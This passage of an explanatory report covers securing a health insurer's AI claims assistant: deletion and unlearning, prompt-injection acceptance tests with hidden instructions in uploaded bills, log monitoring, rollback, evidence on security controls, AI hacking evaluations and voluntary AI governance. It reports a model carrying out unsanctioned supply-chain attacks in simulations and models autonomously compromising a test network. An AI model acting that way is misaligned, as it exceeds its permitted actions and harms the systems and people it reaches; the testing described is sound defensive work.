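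Deleting data is harder than setting a limit on how long to keep it. Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, warns that a company can document a retention period or offer an opt-out and still have a training job that ignores it. The insurer can test deletion by creating a file for a fictional member, letting the assistant use it, deleting it, and then searching for her name in the index, the saved answers, the logs and any data the vendor still holds.

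Backups need a different method because editing them is slow and risky. The insurer can encrypt each month's logs with a separate master key and destroy every copy of that key when those logs are due for deletion. Nobody can then read that month's entries in the backups. Destroying a single file's data key would not work in the system described earlier, because the backup contains an encrypted copy of that key beside the file.

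### Records that a model has already learned

Deleting a claim from the archive does not change a model that has already trained on it. Each training step adjusts a large share of the weights, and later steps build on the result, so the claim is not stored in any single place. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* notes that AI companies struggle to honour people's data rights for reasons like this.

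Retraining without the record is the dependable remedy, but it takes a lot of computation. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each, and combining their answers. With 20 parts, one deletion requires retraining only one model, or about a twentieth of the work. The saving disappears if requests accumulate. With 100 deletions spread at random, the chance that a given part contains none of the deleted records is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the company would have to retrain almost every model.

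Other methods adjust the finished model to suppress what it learned, but the information may remain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested several in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). Models adjusted to forget certain material while staying useful still retained 21% of it on average. Compressing the weights to 4 bits, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, raised the figure to 83%.

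The insurer should therefore decide before training whether it could accept never removing a record. If it does train, it can test the model for leaks. Data Governance Signal lists PANAME, a new open-source library for this purpose from the French data protection authority and its partners. Finding no leaks would be reassuring, but it would not prove that a better attack would also find none.

### What holding less data is worth

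The insurer's earlier spending calculation, based on the Gordon–Loeb model, assumed a $20 million loss from a breach. Suppose that half of its 2 million records belong to former members and that it can lawfully delete them. If the loss is proportional to the number of records held, deleting them reduces it to $10 million. The other assumptions stay the same.

| | 2 million records | 1 million records |
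|---|---|---|
| Loss from a breach | $20 million | $10 million |
| Best additional spending | $532,000 | $347,000 |
| Remaining chance of a breach | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| Expected loss after spending | $632,000 | $447,000 |
| Spending plus expected loss | $1,165,000 | $794,000 |

Deletion would save about $370,000, so it would be worthwhile if it cost less than that. This estimate assumes that the loss falls in proportion to the number of records, which is generous. Investigators and lawyers cost money even after a small breach, and former members' records may be less sensitive than those of current members. If $4 million of the loss were fixed, halving the records would reduce the loss only to $12 million. The total cost would then be about $880,000, and the saving about $285,000.

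The table also shows a higher risk for the members who remain. Because the insurer has less to lose, its optimal security spending under the formula falls, and the chance of a breach rises from 3.2% to 4.5%. If the insurer kept spending $532,000, the chance would stay at 3.2%, and its total expected cost would be only about $54,000 above the minimum. That seems a reasonable price, especially as the formula doesn't include harm to members.

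### When someone needs the data

Some tasks need more data. A fraud investigator may have to compare five years of bills to notice that a clinic charges for the same operation every spring. The insurer can give the fraud team its own system, with its own purpose and permissions, without giving the claims assistant access to five years of bills it does not need.

Bias testing conflicts more directly with keeping less data. If the insurer deletes every record of ethnicity and disability, it cannot easily tell whether the assistant recommends refusal more often for some groups. But it needs these details for only a sample of claims. About 1,800 claims from each group would give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 10% and 13%. It could ask volunteers for the information, store it separately, and let only the testers use it.

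Privacy techniques can introduce bias. NIST warns that differentially private synthetic data, which imitates real records, may skew the distribution and so distort models trained on it. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for groups with little data. The insurer should compare accuracy for each group before and after applying such a technique, since accuracy could fall slightly on average but sharply for members with rare conditions.

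Security staff want detailed logs kept for a long time, because they may discover an intruder months after the break-in. IBM's 2025 breach study put the average time to identify and contain a breach at 241 days, well over the insurer's 90-day limit. One compromise is to delete the full text after 90 days but keep a smaller record of the file numbers, model version, tool calls and approvals for two years. Investigators could still find out which members' files the assistant opened, though they might not be able to read exactly what it wrote.

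Courts can override a retention policy. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and others, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI's duty to preserve new output ended that September. According to OpenAI, the order did not affect business customers with zero-data-retention contracts, because there was nothing to preserve. Zero retention therefore protects the insurer better than a vendor's promise to delete prompts after 30 days.

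The insurer may face such orders itself, and once it expects a lawsuit, it generally must keep relevant evidence, even if that evidence is due for deletion. Its deletion software therefore needs a way to exempt particular records. Without one, a dispute over a single dental claim could force the insurer to stop all deletion.

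## Testing whether the controls work

The insurer's security design now includes a permission check before every search, a token for each task, encrypted files and limits on how long it keeps data. Its board still wants to know whether the assistant can safely send letters. A control can fail under attack, or it can withstand every attack in a test but prevent little harm, for instance because real attackers get in another way.

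| Question | Method | Example at the insurer | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the control present? | Document review, interviews, configuration checks | The live settings limit each token to one claim | Whether an attacker can get round it |
| Does it work under attack? | Adversarial tests | Testers upload bills with hidden instructions | Whether real attackers use other methods |
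| Does it reduce harm? | Incident records, insurance data | Misdirected letters before and after the change | Whether something else caused the difference |

### Checking that a control is present

SP 800-53A, NIST's companion guide to the SP 800-53 catalogue, lists three ways to assess a control: examine, interview and test. To assess access enforcement (AC-3), an assessor could read the insurer's access policy, ask the claims systems manager how exceptions work, and try to open a file they aren't authorized to open.

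The live settings are better evidence of whether the controls work than the written policy is, and software can compare them with the approved settings every night. If an engineer expands the permissions on the assistant's access tokens during a Friday outage and forgets to restore the limits, a nightly check will find the change by Saturday, while an annual review could take a year to find it.

It is also safer to start the check from a list of every place that holds member data. An assessor who asks for all encrypted databases and confirms their encryption will miss an unencrypted copy on a developer's machine.

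### Attacking the assistant 300 times

For the acceptance test, the insurer sets up a copy of the system with files for fictional members, each containing a unique phrase. Testers upload bills and letters with planted instructions. An attempt counts as a breach if a member's phrase appears in a letter to someone else, the assistant opens a file outside the claim, or the assistant proposes a payment to a new account. Software can check for all three, so the result does not depend on a tester's impression.

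Suppose the testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that the insurer cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

This gives the rule of three, a shortcut that puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n attempts without a success. Thirty failed attempts give a limit of about 10%, and 3,000 give about 0.1%. A single breach in 300 attempts would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. If the insurer then fixed the fault, it would have to start counting again, because the earlier attempts were against a different system.

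The attempts also have to be independent. If the testers use 30 techniques with ten wordings of each, and all ten wordings tend to succeed or fail together, the test provides closer to 30 attempts' worth of evidence than 300. The limit covers only attacks like those tried, so testing 300 hidden lines in bills provides no assurance about instructions in a photograph. It also doesn't cover an attacker who keeps adjusting the text, which is how researchers broke most of the published defences against prompt injection. If the testers divide the 300 attempts evenly among six routes into the system, each route gets 50 attempts and has a limit of about 6%.

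The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has released an open-source tool called optstop that could help divide the testing work. It continues tests whose results are still uncertain and stops those whose estimates are precise or stable enough.

The testers should also bypass the model. They can use the assistant's own account and token to request a forbidden file, an unlisted address and a new bank account directly. A fixed rule gives the same result every time, so one test of each case is more informative than hundreds of letters, and the result still holds when the vendor changes the model. Without these tests, if a filter stopped all 300 letters, the testers would not learn whether the permissions behind it worked.

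An assistant that refused every request would pass all these tests, so the insurer also has to run tests with ordinary claims and set a minimum score for both.

### When to test again

| Change | What it can affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The response to every planted instruction | All 300 attempts and the ordinary claims |
| New tool | The harm that a successful injection can do | Direct tests of the tool's rules, alone and combined with other tools |
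| New data source | Who can plant text, and which records the assistant can read | Permission tests, and injections through that source |
| New standing instructions (the system prompt) | How the model treats requests and documents | About 100 earlier attacks and the ordinary claims |

A new model version can improve in one respect and get worse in another. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Neither test measures how the insurer's assistant handles a dental appeal, so the insurer has to repeat its own tests when the model changes.

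OpenAI also tries jailbreaks from earlier test periods on its new models, a practice called regression testing. The insurer could likewise save every attack that works and try it on new models. However, the vendor may have trained the new model to resist well-known attacks, so the testers need some new ones too. Running 50 of the saved attacks every night would also help detect changes the vendor didn't announce.

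### Who reads the logs

The insurer already plans to record the files, tool calls, rules and approvers for each letter. To detect attacks, it also needs to log refused requests and changes to the assistant's settings, and someone has to read the entries.

In August 2026, CISA published the results of simulated attacks on two operators of US critical infrastructure. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that one security team stopped an intrusion within minutes, while the other received alerts but largely let the attack continue. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) adds that one organisation did not know about the breach until CISA told it. CISA eventually gained full control of both networks, so a fast response to one alert was not enough. After an earlier exercise at a federal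 agency, CISA (2024) concluded that the agency did not effectively collect, keep or analyse its logs, and that bureaucracy and decentralised teams had hindered its defenders.

The number of log entries makes this harder. If 400 clerks each handle 25 claims a day and the assistant makes 12 tool calls per claim, the log records 120,000 tool calls a day. If only 0.1% of them triggered an alert, reviewing the 120 alerts at five minutes each would take ten hours. The insurer should therefore choose a few signals that rarely cause false alarms and decide in advance how to respond to each.

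| Signal | Who reads it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Any access to a fictional member's file, which no real claim involves | Security analyst on duty, at once | Suspend the assistant's account |
| Several refused requests while handling one claim | Security analyst on duty, within 15 minutes | Stop the task and examine the documents the assistant read |
| A change to the standing instructions or tool rules | Claims systems manager, the same day | Reverse it unless it matches an approved change |
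| A random sample of 50 letters a day | A senior clerk | Report any detail that the letter did not need |

The random sample is meant to catch disclosures that break no rule, such as a remark about depression in a request for an invoice. If the clerk reads 1,000 letters over 20 working days and finds no such disclosures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on their rate.

The analyst needs the authority to suspend the assistant without waiting for the claims director. The insurer can test this by running some attacks unannounced and timing the response.

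### Restoring a known good version

A version of the assistant is "known good" only if it passed the tests and nobody has altered it since. After each successful acceptance test, the insurer should save the standing instructions, tool rules and search settings as a set, with the model's version number and a checksum that would reveal any change. Restoring only one old part could create an untested combination.

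If the logs show that an attacker planted a single document, staff can remove it along with its index entries and any saved answers that drew on it. If they cannot tell how much the attacker changed, they have to restore the whole store:

1. Disable the tools that send letters and propose payments, and preserve the logs.
2. Find the date of the first suspicious change and restore the last backup from before it.
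3. Screen the documents that arrived later and add them back.
4. Rebuild the search index and erase all saved answers.
5. Repeat every deletion made since the backup, because the restored files include members whose data the insurer has already erased.
6. Run the acceptance tests, then turn the tools back on.

The insurer also has to keep backups long enough. If it keeps 30 nightly copies and discovers the tampering after 45 days, every copy contains the planted text. Keeping a few monthly copies as well would solve this, but the insurer would then take longer to get rid of data it means to delete.

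The insurer relies on its contractual right to an earlier version of the model, and on its staff if no version is safe. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, includes a policy option to require a fallback, such as manual procedures or rule-based tools, for critical security functions that depend on AI. A fallback also suits claims handling, and the insurer could test it by having one office process claims without the assistant for a day.

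### Whether controls reduce breaches

The insurer cannot learn much from its own breach record. In its spending calculation, better security reduced the yearly chance of a breach from 20% to 3.2%. That would give it an 85% chance of going five years without a breach, compared with 33% at the original level. It needs to count more frequent events, such as misdirected letters, or use data from many companies.

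Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with US insurance claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, the insurance broker divided the chance of a claim or notice among companies without the control by the chance among companies with it. A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to have a claim or notice.

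| Control | Companies with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings (hardening) | 96% | 5.58 |
| Limits on administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 |
| Monitoring with alerts | 88% | 2.19 |
| A target of fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 24% | 2.19 |
| Simulated phishing at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 |
| A target of fixing critical flaws within seven days | 53% | 1.57 |

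The figure for hardening is less certain than it looks, because only 4% of companies lacked hardening. In a sample of 1,000 companies, that would be 40. If 2% of the others had an event, a ratio of 5.58 would mean four or five events among those 40, and two fewer events would reduce the ratio to about 3.

Better-run companies also tend to adopt many controls at once, and Marsh McLennan considered each one separately. This may explain why a target for fixing critical flaws, the most dangerous kind, has a lower ratio than one for high-severity flaws. A company that can fix even these less dangerous flaws within a week is probably well run in other ways. Multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, had a ratio of only 0.85 when companies were asked about administrators' accounts alone. Taken literally, it made an event slightly more likely. Companies that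 used it for remote logins, administrators and sensitive data had a ratio of 1.44.

The bias can also make security look harmful. *SoK* (Woods and Böhme) shows that simple correlations can link higher security spending to more breaches, presumably because companies that attract more attacks spend more on defence. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (Jasiak, MacKenzie and Tuvaandorj, 2025) examines 8,377 Canadian firms, of which 22% reported an incident in 2021. No single security measure significantly predicted incidents, but firm size did. Large firms are bigger targets and may notice more of the attacks on them.

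Some findings recur despite these problems. Woods and Seymour reviewed studies of security measures in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2023) and found that attack surface management (reducing what an attacker can reach) consistently ranked first and fast patching second. In 2025, Marsh reported that organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material incident. If the rehearsals caused this difference, they would lower a 20% yearly risk to about 17%, a worthwhile but modest reduction.

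These studies concern individual controls, so they offer little evidence on whether a higher CSF tier prevents breaches. No published study appears to test whether using an AI profile prevents them. The profile by Megas and colleagues is still a draft, and companies have had little time to use it. The insurer could produce some evidence by giving the narrower tokens to a randomly chosen half of its claims teams first, then comparing how often the assistant opens files that are unnecessary for the task between the two halves.

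### How fast the attackers improve

GAO found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating generative AI's ability to attack or defend, so an insurer cannot simply buy a standard test of whether it could withstand an attacker who uses AI. Even a well-designed test goes out of date, and the experts GAO consulted listed outdated frameworks among the obstacles to governing AI.

AISI's tests show how quickly such attackers could improve. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The test simulates a break-in at a small company with weak defences, and no earlier model had completed it. AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Experts reviewed the design, and nobody deliberately left a way in.

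AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra. With no failures in 12 runs, the reasoning behind the rule of three puts GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate in this setting at about 78% or higher, at 95% confidence. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

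The setting favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and neither people nor AI responded to alerts. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Zorz also notes that the network was small, ran without cloud services and lacked one of Windows' main protections for passwords. The result is strong evidence that these models can find their own route through a carefully designed network, but it does not show that they could do so with a security team watching.

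Results also vary with the target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges but none in the "Elite" category.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that later models exceeded even this trend. At the estimated rate, the tasks would become about 1.6 times longer in three months and almost six times longer in a year. The results of an annual attack test would therefore be a poor guide by the end of the year, so the insurer should probably test quarterly, even if it changes nothing in its own systems.

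Most attacks so far have used familiar weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. GAO describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into devices without multi-factor authentication. The insurer should fix these basic faults before it worries about attackers who invent new techniques, but it has less time to fix them than it did a year ago.

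### The paperwork objection

Critics of security frameworks complain that they reward paperwork. A company can write a policy for every outcome, mark all 106 as achieved and remain easy to attack. Some evidence supports this criticism. Federal agencies have to use NIST's controls, yet the agency in the exercise that CISA described in 2024 had insufficient means of preventing or detecting the attack. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that companies now differ mainly in how well they deploy their controls, rather than whether they have them. A yes-or-no questionnaire would not measure that difference. West and Gologorsky argue in *Train as you fight* (2026) that checklists and response plans are insufficient without realistic exercises.

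Zero Energy is harder for supporters of frameworks to explain, because the models got in even though its builders followed good practice and had experts review the design. However, the CSF also calls for people to detect and respond to attacks, and the test left this out. The result therefore shows the risk of relying on the Protect function alone.

The CSF lists results, and a policy document does not show that a company has achieved them. Some documents are still necessary for security. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) lists operational silos and technological sprawl among the problems that CISA found in its August exercises. An inventory and a record of who owns each control address those problems, and testers need the inventory to know what to attack.

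Still, the objection is right about incentives. If the claims director's bonus depends on how many outcomes are marked as achieved, he has a reason to accept weak evidence. The insurer can reduce this problem by having someone outside the claims department choose the tests, and by marking an outcome as achieved only while its latest test has not expired. It could also pay testers a bonus for each breach they find, since testers who earn the same whether or not they find one have little reason to try the 301st letter.

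## Getting companies to adopt the framework voluntarily

The insurer is writing a profile and testing its controls because its board wanted an answer about the assistant. NIST cannot require other companies to do the same, since the CSF is voluntary for them and an AI profile based on it would be too. Companies have had the CSF since 2014, so its adoption so far is probably the best guide to how many would adopt an AI version and what might persuade the rest.

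### How many companies use the CSF

The research firm Gartner estimated that 30% of US organisations used the CSF in 2015 and forecast 50% by 2020. *Trends in Security Framework Adoption* (2016), a survey of 338 US IT and security professionals for the security company Tenable, found that 29% said their organisation used the CSF. More used the payment card industry's standard (47%) or the ISO 27000 family (35%). HIMSS, a health technology association, surveyed 239 health-sector security professionals in 2018 and found that 58% used the CSF.

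The two surveys do not show that use doubled, because the later one covered a single sector. In both, respondents decided for themselves what counted as use. A hospital could answer yes whether it had only borrowed the function names for a presentation or had achieved every outcome in its target profile.

The US government has struggled to produce better figures. It divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy and health care, each with at least one lead federal agency. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) found that only two of the nine lead agencies had developed methods for measuring adoption. All 12 organisations that GAO interviewed said they used the framework fully or partly, but GAO had picked them from lists of known users.

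GAO's follow-up, *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), reported that agencies had determined the extent of adoption in three sectors, taken first steps to do so in four and done nothing in nine. Defense One's *Agencies Must Measure Cybersecurity Improvements, Report Says* (2022) names the three as defence contractors, government facilities and water systems. Adoption in the first two is weak evidence of voluntary adoption, because many defence contracts require a related NIST standard and federal agencies have had to use the CSF since 2017.

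The clearest sign of improvement came from the water sector, where the Environmental Protection Agency found that 146 utilities had increased their use of recommended controls by about 32%. However, these utilities had all requested an assessment, and they make up only about 0.3% of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems. The figure also measures the use of controls, not whether the utilities suffered fewer break-ins.

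According to Defense One, agencies have no authority to make private operators report whether they use the framework. NIST could make adoption of the AI profile easier to track by defining "use" before publishing the final version. For example, a company might count as a user if it had a dated target profile for at least one named AI system and test results for at least one gap it had closed.

### Pressure from customers and cyber insurers

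Customers cannot see how well a supplier protects their data, so they have to ask. If an employer with 3,000 staff will buy a health plan only from an insurer whose CSF profile covers its AI systems, the insurer has a commercial reason to write such a profile. The insurer can then require the same of its AI vendor, which can require it of its own suppliers.

Common outcome codes make these demands easier to meet. If 40 employers each sent a different form with 200 questions, the insurer would have to write 8,000 answers, but a single profile could cover most of them. Still, contracts may not have been the main reason for early adoption. In the Tenable survey, about 70% of adopters said they chose the CSF because they considered it best practice, far more than cited a business partner's demand.

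Cyber insurers also send questionnaires, and they can charge more or refuse cover if they dislike the answers. After a claim, they can check whether the answers were true. In 2022, Travelers asked a US court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, a manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the manufacturer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the manufacturer agreed to the cancellation.

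Insurance prices have been a weaker incentive. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues examined policies that US insurers had filed with state regulators. Many insurers charged a flat rate or based the premium mainly on a company's size and industry, and only the more sophisticated insurers adjusted it for specific security controls. A 10% discount on a $300,000 premium would save the health insurer $30,000, far less than the $532,000 in its spending calculation.

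### Ohio's safe harbour and its successors

A safe harbour law offers legal protection to companies that follow a named standard. Ohio's Data Protection Act, which took effect in November 2018, was the first state law to do this for cybersecurity in general. After a breach, it works as follows:

1. People whose data leaked sue the company in tort, the area of law that includes negligence, and allege that it lacked reasonable security.
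2. The company responds that it had a written cybersecurity programme and complied with it.
3. It must prove that the programme reasonably conformed to a framework listed in the law, such as the CSF, SP 800-53 or the ISO 27000 family.
4. If the court agrees, the company defeats the claim even though the attackers got in.

The law's requirements depend on the company's size and resources and the sensitivity of its data. When NIST revises a listed framework, companies have a year to conform to the new version. The defence does not cover breach of contract or protect a company from regulators.

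The insurer's spending model gives a rough estimate of what this defence might be worth. If $5 million of the insurer's $20 million loss from a breach came from tort claims, a defence that always succeeded would reduce the loss to $15 million. The insurer's lowest total expected cost would then fall by about $170,000, so it would pay up to that much to qualify. If it expected the defence to succeed only half the time, the benefit would be about $82,000.

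But as with deleting old records, a smaller loss justifies less security. With a loss of $15 million, the insurer's best additional spending falls to $448,000, and the remaining chance of a breach rises from 3.2% to 3.7%. A safe harbour can therefore improve security at a company that has not yet adopted a framework and slightly weaken it at one that already does more than the framework requires. Governor Ron DeSantis raised a similar concern in 2024 when he vetoed a Florida bill, saying it would encourage companies to do the minimum.

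Several other states have passed laws based on similar ideas.

| State | Year passed | Benefit for a company that follows a listed framework |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 2018 | A defence against tort claims over a data breach |
| Utah | 2021 | A similar defence, unless the company knew of the threat and failed to act in time |
| Connecticut | 2021 | No punitive damages, except in cases such as gross negligence |
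| Iowa | 2023 | A defence against tort claims |
| Texas | 2025 | No punitive damages, for businesses with fewer than 250 employees |

Texas requires less of the smallest businesses, which can qualify with measures such as password rules and staff training. The insurer has 400 claims staff alone, so it is too large to qualify under this law. Tennessee and Nebraska have limited class actions over breaches whether or not a company follows a framework, so those limits give companies no reason to adopt one.

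These laws refer to general security frameworks, and Ohio's does not mention a profile for AI. A company could argue that it conformed to the CSF even if it had never applied PR.AA-05 to its AI assistant. Once NIST finishes the AI profile, a state that wanted to encourage its use could add it to the list for companies that let AI systems handle personal data.

Texas also has an AI law, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. It prohibits developing or deploying AI with certain intentions, such as encouraging self-harm or discriminating unlawfully. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and a company has 60 days to correct a violation after receiving notice. A company has a defence if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the generative AI profile of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, or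 with another recognised AI framework. Finding the violation through adversarial testing can also give it a defence. These defences reward companies for looking for faults, but they would do little for an insurer sued over records leaked through prompt injection.

No published study appears to have measured whether safe harbours reduced breaches or made companies adopt a framework. Such a study would be difficult because a large company usually has one security programme for all the states where it operates. The closest evidence concerns encryption, which many states reward by exempting encrypted data from their breach-notification laws. In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011), Miller and Tucker found no decrease in publicised data losses at US hospitals that used encryption, and losses from internal fraud and missing equipment increased. This is a reason to reward tested results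 as well as having a control in place, although it does not prove that encryption was harmful.

### When a voluntary standard becomes reasonable care

In states without a safe harbour, a court may still look to a voluntary standard to decide whether a company took reasonable care. A member suing the insurer could ask why it gave an assistant access to 2 million records when the CSF calls for least privilege. The insurer could respond with its profile and dated test results. Because either side could use the framework, a company has some reason to follow it before anyone sues.

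Following common practice does not guarantee that a company will win in court. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court found tugboats unseaworthy because they had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though most tugs did not carry radios. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. AI companies could face the same argument if none of them limited what their agents could do.

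Regulators have taken different positions on voluntary security frameworks. The Federal Trade Commission said in 2016 that using the CSF does not by itself prove that a company has met its legal duties. In the same year, California's attorney general said that a company lacked reasonable security if it failed to adopt all the relevant CIS Controls, a separate voluntary list of security measures.

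The health insurer has a more definite incentive. When the health department sets HIPAA penalties, a federal law of January 2021 requires it to consider whether the organisation had recognised security practices in place for the previous 12 months. Those practices can include the CSF, but a company that starts them only after a breach gets no credit for that breach.

### Executive Order 14409

The federal government has also used voluntary arrangements for the most advanced AI models. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

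A developer that takes part can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government then choose those partners together to strengthen critical infrastructure. The order calls for confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk protections around the government's access, but it sets no security standard for the developer's own systems. It contains no penalty for not taking part and says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

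*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) warns that this voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers decline to participate or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would create a target for attackers. The government reportedly finished the framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the unknowns.

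### Why some analysts call it licensing

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Froman reports in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the restriction covered all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), the administration lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

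OpenAI then said on June 26 that, at the government's request, it would first launch GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, making the framework voluntary in name only.

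Conner wrote both that article and the October one, so they count as one opinion. But the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with different politics, reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). It added that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a developer had to do to get approval. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), published the day Trump signed the order, welcomed it for rejecting mandatory licensing but warned that the review could become a gatekeeping system that favoured established companies.

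"Licensing in practice" seems a reasonable description of what happened in June and July, because a developer that has just seen a competitor lose its best model has little practical freedom to refuse a request. The label is open to a fair legal objection, since the order itself never required approval, the export controls rested on separate legal powers, and OpenAI agreed to the request. Ordinary licensing would at least give a developer published conditions and usually a way to appeal.

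Secret conditions also make it harder for companies to prepare. A developer can compare its security with NIST's public draft profile and fix the gaps, but an outsider cannot do this with an unpublished framework. If companies expect that a voluntary programme may lead to restrictions, they may share less with the government. NIST should keep the CSF clearly separate from decisions about releasing models.

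### The September accord and the Paris Call

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, including unintended hacking. An internal team should check these controls, an independent outsider should assess them, and a committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

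This resembles the way banks separate the people who run controls from those who audit them, and it could help with the problem of companies assessing their own work. However, the accord sets no standard for the outside auditor, so an auditor could confirm that the company's controls work as intended without checking whether a competent attacker could steal the model's weights.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In October, Trump announced a federal task force to coordinate the government's work with AI companies and infrastructure operators. CISA has no visible role in it (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

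The Paris Call followed on November 9. Its signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, comply with safety standards recognised by national authorities, and share information about serious cyber incidents. Developers promised to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training. They also agreed to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", wording that allows them to decline it.

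The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies as signatories and said the statement was open to new endorsements. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitted the Japanese company Sakana AI, without explanation.

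| Arrangement | What it asks on security | Who takes part | If a company breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Early government access to models with strong hacking abilities | Developers that choose to; the terms are unpublished | No stated penalty, though the government used export controls separately |
| White House accord | Monitoring, internal checks, an outside audit and board oversight | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | No new legal duty or penalty |
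| Paris Call | Recognised standards, outside evaluation, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms | Nine countries and nine companies on the Dutch list, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI | No stated penalty |

Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the accord, which Google and Meta signed instead. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the United States and China also stayed out of the Paris Call and that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked enforcement power. Neither document contains the access, encryption or data rules that a CSF profile would.

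Both could still have some legal effect. If a company publicly claimed to have an independent audit and had none, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive. A customer could go further by writing the promise into its contract. The health insurer could require its vendor to supply a summary of each outside audit and correct serious findings within 60 days, and could reserve the right to end the contract if the vendor did not.

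### The case for voluntary adoption

Voluntary arrangements can move quickly. NIST produced the first CSF within a year of President Obama's order, and six competing AI companies agreed to the September accord at a single meeting. Speed is useful because attackers' abilities may be doubling every few months. But more detailed documents take longer, and NIST's voluntary control overlays for AI are already behind schedule.

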